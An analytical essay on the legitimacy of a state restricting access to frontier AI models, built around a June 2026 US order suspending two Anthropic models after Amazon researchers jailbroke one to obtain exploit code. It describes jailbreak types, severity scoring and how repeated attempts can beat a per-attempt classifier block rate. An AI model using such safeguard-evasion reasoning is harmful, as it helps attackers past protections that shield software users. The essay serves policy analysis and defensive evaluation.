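# When may a state restrict access to a frontier AI model on incomplete and contested evidence of danger?

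## What makes a state's restriction on an AI model legitimate?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government and Anthropic disagreed from the start about how much danger there was. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

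The order is an access restriction, meaning any state measure that limits who may use an AI model. Governments direct such measures mainly at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair will find the same flaws for an intruder. An official who waits for proof of danger may act too late, but acting without proof may needlessly take a useful tool away from millions of people.

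### How people reach a model

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Most users instead rely on a hosted service, through an app or through software that sends requests to the developer, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Others use a cloud platform, such as Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which offers the model to its own business customers. Some developers publish the weights for download, and these models are called "open-weight".

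A state can shut off a hosted service or a cloud platform because every answer depends on machines that a known company runs. One letter to that company is enough, and in June Anthropic shut down both models within hours. If a model's weights can be downloaded, a state can forbid further publication but cannot recall the copies people already have. Those copies sit on computers in many countries, their owners are mostly unknown, and an order to the developer will not delete them. The last effective moment to restrict an open-weight model is therefore before release, whereas a state can restrict a hosted model later and can reverse its decision.

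The availability of open-weight models also limits what a suspension can achieve. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the debate focuses on closed models although some open-weight models now come close to them on cybersecurity benchmarks. Closed models still lead in the hardest kinds of exploitation. The benefit of suspending one depends on what it lets an attacker do that other available tools don't.

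Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. According to Anthropic, training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block harmful ones, and staff review past use for signs of misuse. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by setting them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so users are sometimes refused needlessly.

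A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks affect only the safety margin and unlock little of use to an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by the capability it adds, the number of attack tasks it works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These distinctions are sensible, but Anthropic drew them up while defending its own product. It put the June jailbreak in the mildest group.

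### From a request to a full suspension

The mildest restriction is a request to delay. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to delay the general release of its GPT-5.6 model and start with a small set of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Such a request has no formal legal force. A White House official later said that no permission "is required or granted", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

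OpenAI agreed and limited the release to trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before the general public or instead of it. About 20 companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. This difference matters because a government that approves each customer can also refuse one.

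A nationality bar shuts out foreign nationals, wherever they are. A licence requirement means a company needs official permission before supplying the product to certain people or places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, can impose one by published rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that did so for certain data centres that give Chinese companies, among others, remote access to advanced chips. That rule concerns chips rather than models, but it is public and covers every firm in the category. BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. A full suspension, the most drastic measure, removes everyone's access.

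One measure can belong to several of these kinds. The June order was probably a licence requirement in legal form, since Rozenshtein thinks an is-informed letter is the likeliest basis. It was worded as a nationality bar but had the effect of a full suspension. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, described officials as now controlling which companies had access. During those two weeks, a user in Lyon or Ohio could have learned very little about their access from the order's legal form.

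### Legality, legitimacy and acceptance

People who argue about restrictions on AI models often confuse legality, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy. A restriction is legal if a valid law gives the official the power to impose it. It is legitimate if the decision-maker has the right to decide and does so in a way that those subject to the decision have reason to accept. It is perceived as legitimate if companies, the public and other governments actually accept it.

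A restriction can be legitimate, lawful or accepted without being either of the other two. Suppose a county commissioner with full statutory power closes a bridge to punish a town for its vote, and the whole county is outraged. The closure is lawful, but it is neither legitimate nor accepted. Now suppose the county's bridge engineer finds deep cracks, publishes the measurements, hears objections and closes the bridge. This closure is legitimate even if commuters don't believe the findings and the statute behind the office lapsed a month earlier without the engineer knowing. If a popular radio host blocks the bridge because of a rumour and everybody cheers, the closure is accepted but has no legal basis or legitimacy.

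The engineer's case resembles a well-known one in international affairs. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the approval of the UN Security Council. In *The Kosovo Report*, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo judged the intervention "illegal but legitimate" because diplomatic options had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's population from a long oppression. The commission wanted to close this gap between law and legitimacy, and proposed written principles for future cases.

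Social scientists have often treated legitimacy as acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when people believe that it is. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, objects that on this view a government could become legitimate through good publicity. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and a mismatch between the two counts against it even if no one has noticed. Legitimacy then has three conditions, each a matter of degree: the power follows established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and the ruled have shown consent through their actions.

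Beetham thus treats legality as the first level of legitimacy, so the phrase "illegal but legitimate" fits his scheme awkwardly. It still helps in practice to ask the legal question separately, because a court can settle whether an official broke the law, while Beetham concedes that nobody has the final say on whether the law itself is justifiable.

Acceptance is also hard to observe. People may comply because they think an order rightful or because they fear the penalty, and Scharpf warns in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (2007) that conduct alone does not reveal which. Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) rejected the order's basis. OpenAI agreed to the limited release but said, according to the German broadcaster DW, that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".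 In Beetham's account, even a self-interested agreement can confer legitimacy, though consent under plain duress counts against it. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two newest models, so its agreement is weak evidence of either voluntary consent or duress.

### Four tests

Most theories of legitimacy are about whole systems of government, but they can also help judge a single order, because people challenge and defend particular policies in the same terms, as *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2006) notes. Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from government by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from institutions that tend to solve the people's common problems. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) adds the quality of the process between the two, judged by its accountability, transparency,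 inclusiveness and openness. Together with Beetham's levels, these ideas yield four tests for a restriction: authority, evidence, procedure and even treatment.

**Authority** concerns who gave the official the power to restrict a model. In a democracy, that power should come from a statute passed by an elected legislature. Scharpf accepts that unelected agencies may make policy, because legislation normally sets their purposes and means and a majority can take the power back. The test therefore requires more than legality. Even if a court finds that an old statute covers a new technology, one can doubt that any legislature chose to give the official this decision.

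The **evidence** test is whether the decider had good grounds to believe in the danger. It follows from output legitimacy, which Scharpf cautions must be argued from arrangements that generally serve the common interest, not from satisfaction with one result. Happening to stop an attack does not make a ban based on a hunch legitimate, and a ban based on sound evidence remains legitimate even if the danger later proves smaller than it seemed.

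*Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) sets out a further reason for the test, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz holds that an authority is normally justified when people better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by judging for themselves. An AI company already has good reason not to arm attackers. The state's claim to overrule the company is strong where officials know more, from intelligence or their own testing, or where revenue biases the company's judgement, but weak where the company understands the model and its safeguards better.

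The evidence also has to support the specific complaint. Two days after the order, a senior official blamed it on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the reported flaw, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A record of careless conduct might show that a company deserves less trust, but it would not show what the model can do.

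**Procedure** covers notice, reasons, a hearing and review. Notice and reasons let the company prepare an answer, a hearing lets it present that answer, and review lets someone other than the original official correct a mistake. In an emergency, some of these steps may have to follow the order. Schmidt and Wood hold that good process cannot make up for bad results or for a lack of public say, while bad process can cast doubt on both. For example, a secret process weakens the legitimacy of even a well-founded ban, because outsiders cannot tell it from an arbitrary one. The June letter took effect immediately and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the security concern.

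**Even treatment** means that the state handles like cases alike. Schmidt and Wood describe fairness as visibly applying rules equally and appropriately to all. Checking for it requires comparing one company's case with others. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Such selectivity makes an order look like a punishment.

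The hard part is deciding which cases are alike. Fable 5 resembled other models in what people could get out of it, since Anthropic found that others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. But the capabilities behind its safeguards set it apart, because Anthropic itself ranks Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official who doubted the safeguards could reasonably have compared the models' underlying capabilities instead, but would then have owed an explanation of that doubt.

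The tests apply more strictly to measures that impose heavier burdens. Scharpf argues that the need for justification grows with the importance of the interests a policy overrides. A short delay that a company can safely refuse needs modest support on all four tests. The sudden withdrawal of a product from customers around the world needs much more, and strength on one test does not fully make up for failure on another.

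### Incomplete and contested evidence

Evidence is incomplete when nobody has yet run the tests that would settle a question, or when no test could settle it. Before launch, testers from Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. They would have learned more from further testing, but no amount of testing could prove that such a jailbreak does not exist, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. A state that requires complete evidence of safety will therefore never permit a release, and one that requires complete evidence of harm will not act until an attack has happened.

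Evidence is contested when the parties disagree about what the available facts show. In June, the two sides disagreed about a single jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic saw it as a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor problems. More testing does not end such a disagreement unless the parties first agree on what counts as serious, and Anthropic acknowledged that neither the industry nor governments had a standard for this.

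Evidence can also be contested because one side cannot see it. Anthropic complained on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government previews of new models but keeps the threshold for a "covered" model classified, and RUSI objects that outsiders therefore cannot see the criteria. Companies, in turn, hold usage logs and details of their classifiers that the government cannot see. Neither side can fairly ask the other to take such material on trust, and a shared scoring system doesn't help a party that hasn't seen the facts to be scored, so someone both sides trust has to be allowed to examine the evidence.

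## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Few of the people who made or fought the June order have described it under their own names. The main on-the-record sources are letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic's public statements, a letter from four members of Congress and one official's testimony in July. Most other details come from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously, and each side had reason to blame the other.

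### Before the release

Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April and withheld it from the public because it was good at finding security holes. Through Project Glasswing, 12 American technology and finance companies got it first, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government later approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. Citing The Washington Post, it reports that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more.

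One of the additions was a South Korean telecom that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told reporters that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecom a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic replied, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had cut off the telecom's access without any such threat. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered controls and held off once the access ended.

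The episode damaged trust. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. Anthropic's relations with the government were also poor because of a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, though David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, denied that it played any part in the order.

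On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with lighter safeguards, to Glasswing partners doing defensive security work. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing by early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the release. On 13 June, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified officials several times and that they "did not object". Two days later, Anthropic claimed "explicit approval". Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cited a person close to the company who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and then approved it. The claim of approval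 is stronger than the claim that officials did not object, and both come from the company's side. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June on previews of new models. Several of Lawrence's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

### The Amazon report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. After the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found prompts that got past its safeguards. In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had identified minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it said that the model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. It added that every other model it tested could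 write the same exploit code.

Administration officials gave Lawrence a much more alarming description, saying a workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Outsiders had little evidence to judge which description was right. In Sy and Hudgins' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, broadcast on 16 June, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said few specifics of Amazon's finding were public.

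The report reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They advised him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and stressed that the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models were a worry.

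A source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, concluded on 14 June that it was unclear whether the tests were done at officials' request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks. The answer would help show whether officials went looking for the evidence or heard about it in passing.

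According to Axios, at least five companies besides Jassy's called senior officials with warnings on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Lawrence reports that five other companies testing the release had also found the workaround. If they found it independently, the government had more evidence than one investor's report. Neither account names the companies, and nobody has said publicly what they showed the government.

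### Two accounts of Friday 12 June

Officials say they tried persuasion first. One told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but could not get it to pull the model. Senior White House officials described the export controls to Politico as a last resort, and Bessent reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during one call that he was making a bad decision. A senior official told Lawrence that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

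The best-known version of the government's case came from Sacks, who published it on X the next day. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and it issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of this account. Sacks was no longer the White House's AI czar by then, although he co-chaired a presidential advisory council on science. He presented the account as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand evidence, and he was a frequent critic of Anthropic.

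Anthropic's account begins later in the day. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Amodei and colleagues then argued that the jailbreak was simple, worked on other models and showed no flaw in the safety systems. The company's statement that evening said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Another source close to Anthropic told Lawrence that the company never refused to fix anything.

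The phrase "verbal evidence" describes only what officials had given Anthropic, which also had another source. If Herrera and Nolan are right, Amazon had already told the company about the flaw, and Anthropic said in its statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Anthropic may have lacked the government's reasoning on Friday, but by that evening it had a description of the jailbreak.

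The two accounts agree that the government wanted the models offline before it sent any letter, and that Anthropic left them online. Even by Anthropic's timeline, the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30, almost three hours before the order arrived. The accounts disagree about when the talks began, how much officials disclosed, and whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or refused only to withdraw the models.

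Later reporting does not settle this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), published on 3 July, adds that Lutnick called Amodei on Friday at President Trump's direction. According to a US official, Lutnick told Amodei that the issue needed to be resolved quickly and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. The article reports no refusal on that call and suggests that Lutnick had decided on the letter beforehand, though an earlier refusal to someone else remains possible. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico for the claim that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports half of what Sacks said.

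A week after the order, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded "very quickly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He seems to have been describing the company's conduct after the order, so his praise may be consistent with accounts that Anthropic was defiant before it.

Most likely, each side described the same conversation in its own terms. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A company that thinks a flaw is trivial will argue about how serious it is before offering a fix, and officials who consider the flaw dangerous will hear that argument as a refusal. Only a record of the calls could confirm this.

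### From a nationality bar to a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before transferring either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

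Reports of the letter differ over whether it gave a reason. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws about such users. Both reports can be true, because Lutnick could have named a kind of risk that the law recognises without giving facts to show that the risk existed.

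The White House may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the letter's concern with foreign militaries better than a jailbreak of Fable 5 does. But Albergotti could not establish how the White House had learned of the access or which organisation was involved. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak, so if the suspicion did help prompt the order, Anthropic had no chance to respond to it.

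Americans lost access too, although the order did not mention them. Under the rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic could not give access to a French student in Boston, for example, or to its own foreign employees. Because it could not tell which users the order covered, it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 pm.

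This may have been intentional, though it looks like an accident of drafting. The US official who told Axios about Lutnick's call said that Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans as well. That raises the question of whether export control law permits this, but the gap between the order's wording and its aim also made it harder for the public to see what the government had decided.

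### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Herrera and Nolan relay press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

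The government had still given no official public explanation on 18 June, when four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they posed twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on and who had carried them out. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had measured them all against the same standard. Other questions covered what criteria would be used to restore access and who would decide.

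Their seventh question concerned the central point in the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic. The members asked whether the government had invited the developer to pause, restrict or repair the model before the formal order, and how much time had passed between the first expression of concern and the order. They offered to hear classified material in a closed session, so secrecy alone would not have justified leaving the question unanswered.

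Meanwhile the talks became more technical. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. A US official told Axios that the company arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. Their response is the clearest sign that government testing influenced the outcome, but it concerns the conditions for ending the order and does not show what testing preceded the order.

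### The partial release of 26 June

On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for organisations listed in an annex or for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Lutnick's finding that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Bove, the annex listed over 100 US companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had used Mythos at the start of the month, so a large share of them, including the foreign partners, were still waiting for access.

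Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first, although the complaint had been about the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a short list of known organisations, which the government could inspect one by one, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The government was controlling who had access to the capability, and it evidently did not yet trust safeguards alone to do that. On 27 June the Pentagon and the NSA had still not cleared Fable 5, though other agencies had, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

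In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". He gave no criteria for either decision, so organisations on the list could not safely make plans that depended on continued access to Mythos 5.

### The terms of restoration

BIS withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He added that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither phrase explains what had changed, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which specific changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

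Anthropic's explanation is more concrete. It says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the order is harder to explain. But this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, and it fits poorly with the US official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first round of changes.

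Along with the fix came four commitments, which Anthropic described as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- Government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
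- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic made these promises in a company announcement and attached no penalties for breaking them. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without giving details, so the public cannot tell whether the published list is complete. Anthropic made that earlier commitment while both models were still under export controls, and only weeks after filing for a stock market listing. The promises show what Anthropic would accept to get its products back, but they are weaker evidence that it thought the demands were legitimate.

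### Effects on customers and defenders

The shutdown clearly affected many people, but its effects have hardly been measured. Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is the number who could have used it. Fable 5 had been public for just over three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best tool.

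Cyber defenders had more at stake, because Mythos 5 was built into a programme for repairing important software. The open letter argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Its signatories signed within two days of the shutdown, too early to have observed much harm. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, but this does not show how much losing access harmed them.

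No public figures appear to exist for how many flaws went unrepaired during those weeks, how many attacks succeeded as a result, or how much money customers lost. The government has also not published evidence that the order prevented an attack. Claims that the suspension caused or prevented great damage therefore rest on inference.

After the order ended, users got back a somewhat more restrictive product. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not given a rate.

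### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, took questions about the order in July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's warning, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI.

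Kessler's answer does not give the date of the evaluation. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and Anthropic says it received the demand to take the models down at 1 pm on Friday. If Kessler meant tests from before the launch, the government had those results and, at a minimum, still let the release go ahead. If he meant a check of Amazon's finding, CAISI had less than a day to do it. Tests run after Friday evening could have justified keeping the order in place, but not issuing it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which does not establish the date either.

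Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had preceded the order, and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department had been able to impose the restriction in an afternoon, without the formal agreement of the agencies that later took part in lifting it. The Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office all joined the technical talks on lifting the order, and agency heads gave their approval one after another.

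## How can anyone tell how dangerous a released model is?

Almost everything the public knows about the flaw Amazon found in Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which was defending its own product. Anthropic has still published enough to show what is in dispute, if we separate several claims that people treat as one when they say someone has "jailbroken" a model.

### What a jailbreak report shows

A person who reports a jailbreak may mean that a safeguard failed, so that the model answered a request its developer wanted it to refuse. They may also mean that the answer was harmful, or that an attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere. A model's added capability is what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

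Suppose a user tricks a model into explaining how to open a cheap padlock without the key. A safeguard has failed, and the explanation could help a thief. But thieves can learn the same thing from online videos, so the model hasn't increased what they can do.

Each claim about a model's danger needs its own evidence. A transcript can prove that a safeguard failed, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether the output was harmful. Showing that the model added capability requires a second experiment, in which someone tries the same task with other tools.

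Even a transcript can be misleading. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic investigated a separate claim that someone had broken Fable 5's safeguards and found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information from public sources. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* adds that getting a model past a conversational refusal is different from defeating its classifiers, which run separately and can still block the worst requests.

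Both sides in the Amazon case agree that a safeguard failed, but whether the output was harmful is less clear than Anthropic suggests. On 30 June Anthropic described what the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". In early July it published a list that sorts cyber tasks into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders want the capability. The list classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk dual use. It classes developing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in, as high-risk dual use, and Anthropic says it blocks models from generating them automatically.

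By this list, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk, but their one piece of exploit code belonged to a class that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. Defenders often write such demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, so the code may have been harmless. Anthropic has not named the software involved, so outsiders cannot check.

### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence concerns how much Fable 5 adds to what other models can do. It gave less capable models the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. It named three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also tested eight models on the single exploit, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. Five were Anthropic's own (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), and the others were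 GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

The results for Haiku and Kimi are especially useful to Anthropic. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the exploit cannot have been very difficult. An American order against Anthropic does not restrict access to Kimi. If the results are right, attackers could still use other models to do everything Amazon had shown Fable 5 could do, even after Fable 5 was switched off.

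But Anthropic tested the other models only on the flaws that Amazon happened to find, and a test that every model passes cannot show which model is the most capable. A more informative experiment would use Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with much harder targets, to see whether it draws out the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Anthropic may have run that experiment, or it may mean only that Amazon's report showed no such capability.

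Anthropic also gave no success rates. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts and a model that finds it every time can both "identify" it, but the second saves an attacker far more work. Anthropic also didn't say how much guidance the other models received, which matters because finding a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it somewhere in a large program. These omissions don't make the results wrong. Government testers could have repeated the experiment quickly, and the government has published nothing that contradicts the results.

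### What the new classifier fixed

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's new classifier acts on requests and doesn't change the model's abilities, so Fable 5 can still find the same flaws. The block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new technique.

It is also a rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might detect a long run of them. Anthropic also says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

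It matters more that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which is among the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests. But if Anthropic is right about what the model can do, the new classifier repaired a safeguard whose failure had created little danger.

The repair caused more false alarms for users. Some false alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will stop about 100 harmless requests for every attack.

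*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the relaunch some users complained of tighter limits on coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions. A classifier for cyber requests would not explain the biology refusals, so the complaints don't reliably show how the June fix affected users.

The public knows of CAISI's praise for both the old and new safeguards only through Anthropic, so the praise is weaker evidence than a published CAISI finding would be. It also concerns the safeguards as a whole, and safeguards that are very strong in general can still fail against one technique.

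### A scale for severity

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 goes to output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out what works.
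- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

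If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for example because one output alone is dangerous enough to need a response, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known ones.

The Amazon finding's score depends heavily on whether one uses Anthropic's account or that of the officials who told Lawrence that the finding unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

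| Criterion | Amazon finding, on Anthropic's facts | Amazon finding, on officials' facts | Universal jailbreak posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
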